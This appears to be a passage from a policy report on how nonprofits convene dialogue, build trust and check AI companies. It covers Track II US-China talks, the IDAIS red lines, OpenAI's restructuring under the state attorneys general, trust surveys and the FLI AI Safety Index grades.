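Someone then has to write the joint text. The host can save time by bringing a finished statement, but guests are more likely to defend a text they helped to write. If the whole group gets stuck, the host can give the question to a few members with something in common. Peter Jones, an experienced organiser of unofficial talks, suggests that Indian and Pakistani submariners might agree where a larger group from the two countries could not. Translation also needs care, because some AI safety terms have different shades of meaning in English and Chinese.

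A published statement can show people in each country that experts in the other are worried too. In the stag hunt, that could raise confidence among developers who did not attend. But a text that everyone can sign is likely to be vague, and it will attract less attention if the host keeps the participants' names secret. Guest and colleagues suggest naming only participants who are happy to be named.

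The last step is follow-up, which is easy to neglect because everyone has another job. Organisers can invite the same people again to build trust, or invite new people to widen the network of contacts. In *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*, Harris and Deb (2024) proposed that foundations go further and pay for a standing body to coordinate discussions among governments. Deb himself works for a philanthropic organisation.

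### Unofficial talks between states

Diplomats call official talks between governments Track I. Track II talks are unofficial meetings where members of hostile states or groups look for ways to resolve or manage their conflict. The participants may know ministers well, but they speak only for themselves. Track 1.5 is a mixed form in which officials attend in a private capacity.

When two governments are not talking, an invitation from either one is a political act. Accepting it may look like weakness at home, and a failed meeting can embarrass both sides. An invitation from a nonprofit has much less political significance. At the meeting, a scientist can suggest something that a diplomat could not, and if the other side dislikes the idea, neither government has made an offer or been refused.

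One side in these talks is usually closer to its government than the other. Guest and colleagues expect participants from Chinese institutions to have closer links to their government than Americans have to theirs, as Soviet scientists did at Pugwash. These links may limit what they can say, but may also help their government learn what was discussed. Critics at home may accuse American participants of helping an adversary or conducting foreign policy without permission. President Johnson's administration kept away from Pugwash for fear of such attacks.

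The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and a centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing have held unofficial (Track II) talks on AI and national security since 2019. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) credits these talks with helping to prepare an official meeting on military AI in Geneva in May 2024. The order of events fits this claim, but both governments had their own reasons to meet. It is easier to show that the unofficial talks lasted, since they were still going on in May 2026, when MacCarthy and Schonander were calling for a new official dialogue.

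That September the US and Chinese governments agreed to continue talks on AI safety and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, as Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. The summer's incidents probably contributed more to this agreement than seven years of unofficial talks, though those unofficial talks may have given officials some ideas.

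### Pugwash and the two Asilomar conferences

The Pugwash conferences began in 1957, when 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in the Canadian village of that name. Admirers credit the conferences with helping to make several arms control treaties possible, and in 1995 Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Joseph Rotblat, one of its founders. The conferences' contribution is hard to isolate because many of the scientists also advised their governments directly.

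In 1962 American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference proposed sealed, automatic earthquake detectors that could reveal secret underground nuclear tests. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took up the proposal in his letters to President Kennedy. The two governments still could not agree on how many inspections to allow. Their 1963 treaty banned all nuclear tests except underground ones, so it did not use the detectors.

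The Asilomar conference of 1975 had a more direct result. About 140 people, mostly scientists, met in California to discuss recombinant DNA, a new way of combining genes from different organisms. Researchers had already voluntarily paused some experiments. At the conference they worked out precautions that were stricter for more dangerous experiments, including the use of modified organisms that could not survive outside a laboratory. According to Guest and colleagues, the US National Institutes of Health and similar bodies abroad then adopted recommendations from the conference's summary statement.

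This success owed a lot to the National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research and so could make safety rules a condition of its grants. The field was also small, and few companies yet had money at stake.

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference on AI at Asilomar, California. It produced 23 principles, each supported by at least 90 per cent of the attendees who voted. One was that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind both signed. California's legislature endorsed the principles in 2018, but no funder or regulator was prepared to impose them on developers, and the race between the companies has become much more intense since. The principles record what the signatories accepted at the time, but there is little sign that they changed what the companies did.

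### Scientists in Venice and campaigners in Geneva

The closest successor to Pugwash in AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists from China, the West and elsewhere. Its host, the Safe AI Forum, began as a project of the research group FAR.AI and is now an independent nonprofit, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). Fynn Heide, who had just co-written the guide for hosts, co-founded the forum.

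| Meeting | Main subject |
|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | A shared understanding of the risks from advanced AI |
| Beijing, March 2024 | "Red lines" that AI development should never cross |
| Venice, September 2024 | How to enforce the red lines |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI systems that do not pursue the goals people intend |

Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first meeting (*Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety*, 2023). Yao and Zhang are prominent Chinese computer scientists, so neither side could easily regard the series as the other's project.

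The texts have become more specific over time. The Beijing red lines would prohibit AI systems that can copy or improve themselves without human involvement, seek power or deceive their creators. In Venice the scientists asked states to prepare for emergencies and support research on independently verifying safety claims, according to a summary of IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). They also proposed requiring developers to show their own country's authorities that a system would not cross the red lines. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* explains that states could enforce common standards by denying market access to those who did not comply. Noema's publisher, the Berggruen Institute, helped host the Venice meeting.

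It is reasonable to credit the dialogues with these texts and with showing that leading scientists in China and the West agree on particular dangers. Their effect on governments is much less certain. The alert system that the US and Chinese governments discussed in September 2026 resembles the emergency planning proposed in Venice, but the attack on Hugging Face would have given them enough reason to want one even without the dialogues. Bengio also leads the International AI Safety Report, which gives him another way to reach the same officials.

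The UN Human Rights Office co-hosted a meeting at the UN's building in Geneva on 8 July 2026, the day after the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance ended. Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026), the organisers' own account, lists 180 attendees: 70 from civil society, 39 from standards bodies and foundations, 24 academics, 19 from governments, 17 from industry and 11 from think tanks.

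The guests discussed red lines based on human rights law, the problems of small Asian AI companies, and safety in countries that depend on foreign AI systems. One group worked on a "Citizens' Track", a plan to connect hundreds of local assemblies to the UN's discussions. In other groups, which met under the Chatham House Rule, people complained that international bodies had created plenty of places to talk but rarely explained how contributions affected the outcome.

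It is too early to judge whether the Geneva meeting will do better by that standard. The hosts launched a project on human rights in AI product design, with a practical guide planned for early 2027. A report on AI safety in the Global South is due in time for that year's AI summit in Switzerland. Both efforts either began before the meeting or would probably have gone ahead without it, so the main evidence of the meeting's own contribution will be whether product teams and governments use the guide and the report.

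### State summits and the Frontier Model Forum

Governments can also convene people, and they can act on the results. *AI Governance, Safety and Infrastructure* (Sengupta, 2026) traces the AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. Governments there signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI, and that same month Britain set up its AI Safety Institute, later renamed the AI Security Institute. At the Seoul summit in 2024, ten members launched an international network of such institutes. Nonprofits had been arguing for these bodies but could not have created them themselves.

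Each host government also sets the agenda according to its own priorities. Bletchley concentrated on extreme risks, while the New Delhi summit of February 2026 took "People, Planet, and Progress" as its theme. Ninety-two countries and international organisations endorsed the New Delhi declaration. A nonprofit can stay with one subject for longer, and some hold their own meetings at the summits. AI Safety Connect holds an event at each summit and another at the UN General Assembly, so that discussions of extreme risks happen every six months. Its founder, Nicolas Miailhe, said in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) that it does some of its work to build trust in private.

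The industry runs its own discussions through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Its members understand frontier models better than almost anyone else. In 2025 they agreed to share information about threats to their models and the weaknesses and worrying capabilities they discover. Engineers in such a setting will tell each other things they would not mention in front of a campaigner or regulator. But the companies control the forum, so it is a poor place to discuss whether they should build a system at all.

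| Host | People it can easily bring | What it can produce | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Ministers and chief executives | Declarations, public bodies and funding | Priorities change with the host |
| Industry association | Technical staff from member companies | Confidential warnings and shared methods | Members control the agenda |
| Independent nonprofit | Critics, rivals and scientists from hostile states | Personal trust, ideas and draft proposals | Nobody has to act on the result |

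### The Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI tried to combine technology companies' knowledge with civil society's criticism. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded it in 2016, and over the next few years it grew to about a hundred members, more than half of them nonprofits. The members were supposed to work out good practice together.

In October 2020 Access Now, an international digital rights group, resigned from the partnership, complaining that civil society's role in it was shrinking. Access Now supported dialogue in principle, but it had not found that membership changed the companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. It had also come to favour a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, which the partnership was unlikely to endorse because its members included developers of facial recognition. Baidu, one of China's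 largest AI companies and the partnership's first Chinese member, had left a few months earlier.

The partnership launched the AI Incident Database in November 2020. In 2023 it published a framework for the responsible use of synthetic media, meaning images, sound and video that AI has generated or altered. OpenAI, TikTok, Adobe and the BBC were among the first supporters, and several supporters later published accounts of how they had applied the framework. Also in 2023, the partnership published guidance on releasing large AI models safely, with stricter recommendations for more capable models.

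This record shows that the partnership does more than talk, but it does not fully address Access Now's complaint, which was about how companies behave. All of the guidance is voluntary. Companies' accounts of how they used the synthetic media framework are better evidence of their behaviour than the framework itself, although they have an obvious reason to choose flattering examples.

Companies' incentives help explain the mixed result. Labelling AI-generated images resembles a stag hunt, since labels are more useful when every large platform recognises them, and each company can gain from joining if it expects the others to join. Giving up a profitable surveillance product is more like a prisoner's dilemma, since each company can gain by keeping its product whatever the others do. A voluntary partnership can make good progress on labels even if it has no way to make a member give up a product.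 Groups that mainly want a ban have good reason to spend their time elsewhere.

### Whether meetings replace action

Within about six weeks in the summer of 2026, the G7 leaders met the heads of AI companies in France, the UN held its Global Dialogue, and the UN's telecommunications agency ran another global AI summit. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) prepared guests for another dialogue in July. A minister can keep busy attending all of these without drafting a law. Attending is harder for small nonprofits, because a week in Geneva may take up much of their travel budget.

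A meeting can lead to rules, as the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA did, and people who draft rules need technical details worked out in advance. But in that case, the National Institutes of Health was ready to use what the scientists wrote. Hosts of AI meetings could copy this by deciding beforehand who should act on the result and by when, then publishing whether those people did.

Companies also gain respectability from joining a partnership that includes their critics. A firm can mention its membership whenever a journalist asks about safety, whether or not it has followed any of the partnership's advice. Access Now's public resignation shows that critics can take this benefit away by leaving, but the threat to leave works best for well-known groups. A small charity that leaves quietly does no harm to the company's reputation. One remedy is for the host to publish which recommendations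 each company has adopted and to let members publish their dissent.

Technical meetings also risk spreading knowledge about how to build more powerful AI. Guest and colleagues advise hosts to forbid participants from sharing technical specifics and to focus on concepts. This may reassure employers who would otherwise refuse to let their staff attend, but it makes it harder for participants to show each other convincing evidence.

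### Whether rivals may lawfully agree to slow down

Competition law normally forbids rivals from agreeing to sell less or to improve their products more slowly. On 18 September 2026, four American consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that they had made such an agreement. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and does not claim that the companies' safety worries are fake.

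Dario Amodei wrote that certain safety conversations would need a narrow waiver from competition law. Two days later Altman announced that OpenAI would not wait for one. The next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that it had been in talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The consumers' lawyers treat this sequence as an offer and an acceptance. OpenAI maintains that its safety discussions need no waiver, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*. The article also cites Bloomberg reporting that suggests the talks were about safety cooperation rather than a general slowdown.

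American officials have been fairly relaxed about AI companies discussing safety with each other, but much less so about exempting them from antitrust law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, argued that competition law doesn't prohibit genuine work on safety and security. But when AI companies asked for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission compared the idea to "moat-digging", meaning it would protect them from new competitors.

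In 2014, the two American competition agencies issued a statement telling companies that they could generally share technical information about cyberattacks. The agencies distinguished this information from prices, output and business plans. AI companies could probably exchange warnings about dangerous behaviour in their models on the same basis, but the precedent does not settle whether they may discuss how fast to develop a model or when to release it. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could regard an agreement to slow development as a restriction on output, and that existing legal protections cover only part of the risk.

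Congress may clarify some of this. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed letting AI companies share information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI systems, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract their data. Bloomberg reported that the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill. The Senate had not begun debating its version by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

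A nonprofit host cannot give its guests immunity from any of these laws. It can keep the agenda narrow, have a competition lawyer in the room, and leave each company to make its own decisions afterwards. These precautions are a drawback in the stag hunt, where a developer most wants to know whether its rival will slow down, because guests cannot safely discuss their development schedules. Hosts who want more than an exchange of technical warnings will therefore need to invite officials. If a government then requires every developer to run the same tests before release, the companies can all slow down without an agreement among themselves.

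## Trust: what it is, and whether people place it in nonprofits

Nonprofits cannot compel anyone, so their forecasts, warnings and meetings only influence people who trust them. Trust is something other people give a person or organisation, whereas trustworthiness is that person's or organisation's own competence, honesty and reliability in a given matter. People can easily trust the wrong person or distrust the right one. Investors trusted Bernard Madoff, who was running an enormous fraud, while some parents distrusted the MMR vaccine and left their children at risk of measles.

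Both examples come from *What makes a Good Auditor?* by the British philosopher Onora O'Neill. She thinks aiming for more trust in general is a mistake, because trust in a fraudster does harm. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she describes the proper aim as "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust".

Placing trust well means asking what we are trusting someone to do. O'Neill would trust one schoolteacher she knows to teach a class to read, but not to drive the school minibus. Similarly, a reader might trust METR to report how AI models performed on its tasks without trusting it to decide whether a government should halt AI development. METR's correction of its own statistics in March 2026 was good evidence of its honesty, though the mistake counted slightly against its competence.

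An organisation cannot make people trust it, but it can give them reasons to. O'Neill buys her socks from a shop that takes them back without asking questions. The shop loses money if she isn't satisfied, so its promise gives her a good reason to trust the socks. The AI Futures Project took a similar risk when it published figures for specific dates in *AI 2027*, because critics could later use them against it.

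Outsiders who lack the expertise to judge the work itself need indirect evidence, such as an audit of a company's accounts or an independent test of an AI model. O'Neill warns that such checks can backfire, citing a midwife who told her that the paperwork took longer than delivering the baby. Even a check that improves an institution's behaviour may not help the public judge that institution if the results are too long and technical for most people to use.

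### How a ban on distributing profits could make cheating less likely

An organisation's legal form could also be indirect evidence of its honesty. Henry Hansmann, an American legal scholar, developed this idea in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980). Weisbrod had explained why some people would pay for public goods that the government didn't provide. Hansmann asked why they would give their money to a nonprofit instead of hiring a company.

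Hansmann argued that companies serve people well when buyers can compare offers beforehand, check afterwards whether they got what they paid for, and obtain a remedy if they didn't. When buyers cannot do these things, which he called *contract failure*, a profit-seeking seller can deliver less than it promised and keep the money it saves. The people who control a nonprofit cannot keep that money, so they have less to gain from cheating.

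Contract failure can happen when one person pays and another receives the service, as when someone gives money for food aid abroad and never meets the people it is meant to feed. It can also happen when the service is hard to judge, as with a nursing home whose residents are too frail to complain. Public goods create a further difficulty, because a donor who gives $1,000 to a $10 million research programme cannot tell whether the gift paid for any extra research. Much work on AI risk has all these features, since donors pay for research that is meant to benefit the public and whose quality hardly anyone can judge.

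Suppose a donor pays $100,000 for a safety test of an AI model. A thorough test costs $100,000 and a careless one costs $40,000, but the donor cannot tell the two reports apart. The owner of a testing company could do the careless test and keep $60,000. The director of a nonprofit could not keep the money, but she could spend it on a better office and pleasant trips, which might be worth $20,000 to her. If both would give up to $30,000 to keep a clear conscience, the owner cheats and the director does the thorough test.

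The ban also has drawbacks, which Hansmann acknowledged. It rules out selling shares, and it gives managers less reason to cut waste because they cannot keep the savings. He therefore expected nonprofits to do well mainly where protection against cheating outweighs these drawbacks. Customers can judge whether a chatbot writes good code, so there is little need for a nonprofit to sell them one.

One objection to the theory is that people also cheat for reasons other than profit. If the director in the example would give up only $10,000 for a clear conscience, she cheats too. She might also exaggerate a danger because frightened donors give more, or hide a result that contradicts what she has argued for years. A nonprofit that tests AI models might soften its report so that the developer lets it test its next model. A ban on distributing profits also doesn't make a nonprofit's staff more competent.

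The ban is also hard to police. Managers can take out profits through inflated salaries or by overpaying a supplier they own. Somebody has to notice and act, and Hansmann recognised that many American states made little effort to do so. If the public trusts the word "nonprofit", dishonest people also have a reason to use it.

### OpenAI's route from laboratory to company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory that intended to make its findings public and free to use, a scholar of nonprofit accountability writes in Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties*. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. OpenAI's nonprofit form fits Hansmann's theory well. Early donors could not check whether the laboratory would develop the technology safely or share the benefits fairly, so the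 rule that nobody could take the profits was reassuring.

Training large models soon cost more than donors would give, which is the weakness Hansmann had identified. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investment. Microsoft put in $1 billion at first and more than $13 billion by 2024. Business Standard reports that Microsoft's share of future profits was capped at 100 times its initial investment. That would allow a return of $100 billion on the first $1 billion, so the cap would matter only if OpenAI became one of the most profitable companies in history.

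The nonprofit still controlled the subsidiary, and Microsoft had no seat on the board. But the ban on distributing profits now applied only to the nonprofit, and most of the work moved to a company with investors. The nonprofit's own expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). In 2024 it received $4,433 in contributions.

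On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board did not need any investor's consent. But nearly all of OpenAI's employees then threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

Many employees stood to gain from the company's growth, so money probably influenced them. They may also have been loyal to Altman or unconvinced by the board, which explained very little. The directors had the legal right to dismiss him but could not keep the organisation running without its staff. Hansmann's theory is about what managers can take out of a nonprofit, and is much less useful for understanding a nonprofit whose staff and main investor can take the work elsewhere.

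In late 2024, investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI converted to a more ordinary business without a cap on profits. OpenAI proposed a new structure in which the nonprofit would no longer oversee the company.

### The coalitions and the attorneys general

Two groups of campaigners opposed the plan in April 2025. A coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. Not For Private Gain, whose supporters included former OpenAI employees, argued that the nonprofit should keep control. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI complained of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. But it sent this reply in mid-May, after it had abandoned the idea of removing the nonprofit from control.

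It is hard to say how much of this was due to the campaigners. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits "engagement and prompting" by the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. Delaware had opened its review in October 2024, six months before the petition. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) says the state's investigation had lasted a year and a half by October 2025. The coalitions did not start either inquiry, but they may have made it harder for two elected officials to accept a weak settlement.

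The campaigners needed those officials because ordinary citizens generally cannot enforce a charity's mission in court. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. The subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must consider society's interests as well as its shareholders'. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and kept about 26 per cent of the shares. Castanet's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* puts Microsoft's stake at roughly 27 per cent. The foundation's control therefore depends on a special class of shares, called Class N, and on the conditions in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

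| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Company board | Only the foundation's board can appoint the company's directors, and it can remove them | The foundation's board may choose to give up the Class N shares |
| Safety decisions | The company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' profits | Directors may disagree about which decisions concern safety |
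| Safety and Security Committee | This committee of the foundation can halt a release even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it | Its members rely on what the company's staff tell them |
| Separate directors | Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, must not sit on the company's board | All the others may sit on both boards |
| Oversight by California | The attorney general gets 21 days' notice before the foundation consents to a change of control or mission | Notice is useful only if the attorney general acts on it |

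The memorandum partly answers the objection that nobody polices nonprofits. California's attorney general may hire experts to review major changes, and the foundation has to pay their reasonable costs. Senior people at the company must also be available to meet with his office every quarter.

Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control of OpenAI was "illusory" because there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the company. The nonprofit board's dismissal of Sam Altman is arguably an exception, though he was reinstated within a week.

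### The foundation a year later

The *OpenAI Report Card* (October 2026), a one-year review of the agreement by opponents of the restructuring, concludes that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. Two of the foundation's 11 directors do not sit on the company's board: Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September, about six weeks before the deadline.

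Critics mainly worry that the other nine directors have to supervise themselves. As foundation directors, their duty is to the mission, but as company directors they must also consider shareholders, except on questions of safety and security. They could also vote to give up the Class N shares, although they would almost certainly have to warn California first.

The *Report Card* also lists deals between OpenAI and companies in which its leaders have invested. About two months after the agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras, in which Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held shares. The critics call this pattern self-dealing. A contract with a director's company can be good value, so the shareholdings alone do not prove that anyone cheated. But such contracts are one way a nonprofit's money can reach the people who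 run it, and the ban on distributing profits does not cover the OpenAI company that signs them.

Other criticisms are weaker. Business Standard reports that OpenAI's 2024 tax form left the word "safely" out of its mission statement. The omission may reflect the company's priorities, but the memorandum ties the legal mission to the certificate of incorporation, not to a tax form, and has separate clauses on safety. The *Report Card* claims that the foundation must properly staff the Safety and Security Committee. The memorandum doesn't directly require this, though the company must lend the foundation staff and resources free of charge. The concern is still reasonable, since a few part-time directors may struggle to supervise a company of OpenAI's size. California's attorney general is investigating the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigation may show how well the committee works.

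OpenAI's foundation held shares and rights to shares worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, which made it the largest American charity by assets, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It had started 2025 with about $14 million.

The OpenAI Foundation has so far given away only a small part of its wealth. It awarded about $41 million in 2025, though most of its new wealth arrived near the end of that year. In March 2026 it pledged $1 billion over the following year for causes including health research and reducing some of AI's harms. By early December it had approved $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026).

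One billion dollars is about 0.6 per cent of the OpenAI Foundation's $167 billion. American private foundations generally have to pay out around 5 per cent of their investment assets each year. The OpenAI Foundation does not count as a private foundation, but if it did, it would have to pay out more than $8 billion a year. Nearly all its wealth is in one company's shares, which are harder to spend than cash. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor, told WTOP News that grants are only part of the question, because the company's products should also serve humanity.

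Elon Musk, an early donor, asked a court to decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) puts his claim at $150 billion. In May 2026 the jury, whose verdict was advisory, found that he had sued too late, and the judge agreed. Following the instructions on the verdict form, the jurors stopped there and never considered whether OpenAI had broken its promises, as Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026) explains. The remaining claims, mainly about competition law, were still in progress that autumn, alongside court-ordered mediation.

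OpenAI's nonprofit form slowed its change into a commercial company and altered the terms, but did not prevent it. OpenAI had to negotiate with two attorneys general for more than a year before it could restructure, and had to accept that the foundation would keep control and that a committee could halt its releases. The attorneys general, as humanity's legal representatives, could obtain these terms only because OpenAI had begun as a nonprofit. By contrast, Anthropic needed no official's permission to drop its pledge to pause development.

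Nonprofit status alone was weak evidence that OpenAI could be trusted in 2016. More useful questions were where the money for large models would come from, and whether the board could carry on if the staff disagreed with it. Few other nonprofits that work on AI risk control a company with outside investors, so most will not repeat OpenAI's history, but they can still be dependent on their funders.

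### What surveys say about trust in nonprofits

O'Neill is sceptical of surveys about trust. In 2007 the polling firm Ipsos MORI found that 90 per cent of Britons generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18 per cent trusted journalists. But a person who distrusts journalists in general may have good reasons to trust a particular one. Such polls also don't measure who deserves trust. They still matter here because a nonprofit that deserves trust but does not receive it will have little influence.

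The largest surveys ask about institutions in general and often use the term NGO (non-governmental organisation), which overlaps heavily with "nonprofit". The public relations firm Edelman (2026) reports that people rated business as more ethical than NGOs for the first time. *Trust in Crisis* (2026), by the research consultancy GlobeScan, still ranks NGOs ahead of business. Three American surveys ask specifically about AI: Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) and Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which the Future of Life Institute published.

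| Survey | Sample and date | Question | Result | Who is behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edelman | Nearly 34,000 people in 28 countries, October and November 2025 | How ethical each institution is | Business scores 20, NGOs 17 | A firm that advises companies on their public image |
| GlobeScan | 16 countries, 2025 | Trust to act in society's best interest | Science and NGOs ahead of business and governments | A consultancy that advises companies on trust |
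| Pew Research Center | US adults, February 2026 | Confidence in the government to regulate AI and in companies to use it responsibly | 67% have little or no confidence in the government, 59% in companies | A nonpartisan research nonprofit |
| Fathom | 2,036 interviews in the US, August and September 2025 | Trust to ensure that AI has proper guardrails | Independent experts 56%, nonprofits 51%, AI companies 50%, federal agencies 42% | An organisation that promotes independent bodies to verify AI |
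| Bryson Gillette | 2,000 US adults, September and October 2025 | Whom people trust for guidance on AI safety | University researchers first, researchers at nonprofits third | A campaigning nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute |

Edelman and GlobeScan may both be right, because they asked different questions. Someone might think a supermarket treats its customers honestly and still doubt that it puts society's interests first. Edelman's result is also an average over very different countries. Its general index of trust in institutions was 80 in China and 47 in the United States, so a three-point gap between business and NGOs may not hold in any particular country.

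Edelman's ethics score for NGOs fell by two points in a year, and GlobeScan found less trust in NGOs in 2025 than in 2024. Neither firm's question mentioned AI. People who hear "NGO" are likely to think of aid agencies or environmental campaigns, so their answers may have little bearing on whether they would trust an institute that tests language models.

Pew's survey shows how quickly trust can follow party politics. In 2024, under President Biden, 70 per cent of Republicans and 54 per cent of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. By February 2026, under President Trump, the figures were 61 per cent for Republicans and 74 per cent for Democrats. Many people were apparently judging whoever was in power. The survey did not ask about nonprofits, but a nonprofit that looks partisan could lose trust in the same way. Edelman found that seven in ten people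 hesitate or refuse to trust someone whose values, background or sources of information differ from their own.

People who distrust governments and companies do not necessarily trust nonprofits. Of these surveys, only Fathom's asked directly about nonprofits and AI, and nonprofits scored one point higher on trust than the AI companies, well within the margin of error. More people trusted the companies "a lot" (20 per cent, compared with 16 per cent for nonprofits), but more also distrusted them (42 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for nonprofits).

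Fathom nevertheless concludes that Americans trust independent experts "far more than government or industry". The experts lead federal agencies by 14 points but AI companies by only six. The wording probably helped the experts too, because Fathom described them as "independent subject matter experts, including those from groups representing the public interest" and the companies simply as "technology companies that are developing AI". Fathom wants independent bodies to check AI, so it has an interest in this result.

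The Future of Life Institute also has a stake in its survey's results, since it is a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence. Even so, respondents trusted researchers at nonprofits less than university researchers and international bodies. One person in five trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety, as did about one in four of those who knew most about what AI can already do. Those who knew least trusted university researchers, nonprofit researchers and the staff of AI companies equally.

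Scientists rank above nonprofits in these surveys. Science and academia come first in the GlobeScan survey, university researchers come first in the Bryson Gillette survey, and independent experts score five points higher than nonprofits in the Fathom survey. People seem to give more weight to expertise than to an organisation's legal form. A nonprofit that employs respected scientists may benefit from their reputation, but that reputation is a reason to trust the scientists on their subject, not to trust the organisation on which laws to pass.

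None of these results measure trust in a particular organisation, such as METR or PauseAI, and most people have probably never heard of either. The officials, journalists and engineers who use these organisations' work can judge them better, so surveying those users would be more informative than another national poll. O'Neill would prefer research on which kinds of accountability make institutions behave better, though she admits that such research is far harder to do.

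## Checking AI companies from outside

People who cannot judge an AI company's safety for themselves can rely on a third-party evaluator, a body outside the developer that tests its models or examines its safety claims. These evaluators mainly grade companies on public information, test models, audit safety claims and investigate incidents. For everything except grading, they need access to things the company controls.

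### Grades, tests, audits and investigations

Grading companies needs the least access to them. For the summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute gathered public documents, research and news about nine companies and invited each to fill in a questionnaire. Seven outside experts, all volunteers, then graded the companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The scale runs from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. The table shows the overall results and the results for three of the six areas.

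| Company | Overall grade | Score | Current harms | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---:|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B− | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C | D+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D | B− |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D− | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | C− | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | C− | F | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D− | F | D− |
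| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | D− |

Small changes in these grades mean little. OpenAI fell from C+ to C, for example, but missed a C+ by only 0.02 points. The grades also depend on the judges' values. The Future of Life Institute campaigns against superintelligence, and its panel includes the president of Encode, an advocacy group. A reader who thinks extinction is far-fetched can ignore the existential safety column and still learn from the others.

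Companies earn these grades mostly for having good policies and being open about them. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the grades are "not certifications of how safely individual models perform". The institute hopes that low grades will embarrass companies into improving, but there is little sign yet that this works on the hardest questions. The reviewers found that the four highest-ranked companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that has begun to erode before governments have a lasting replacement.

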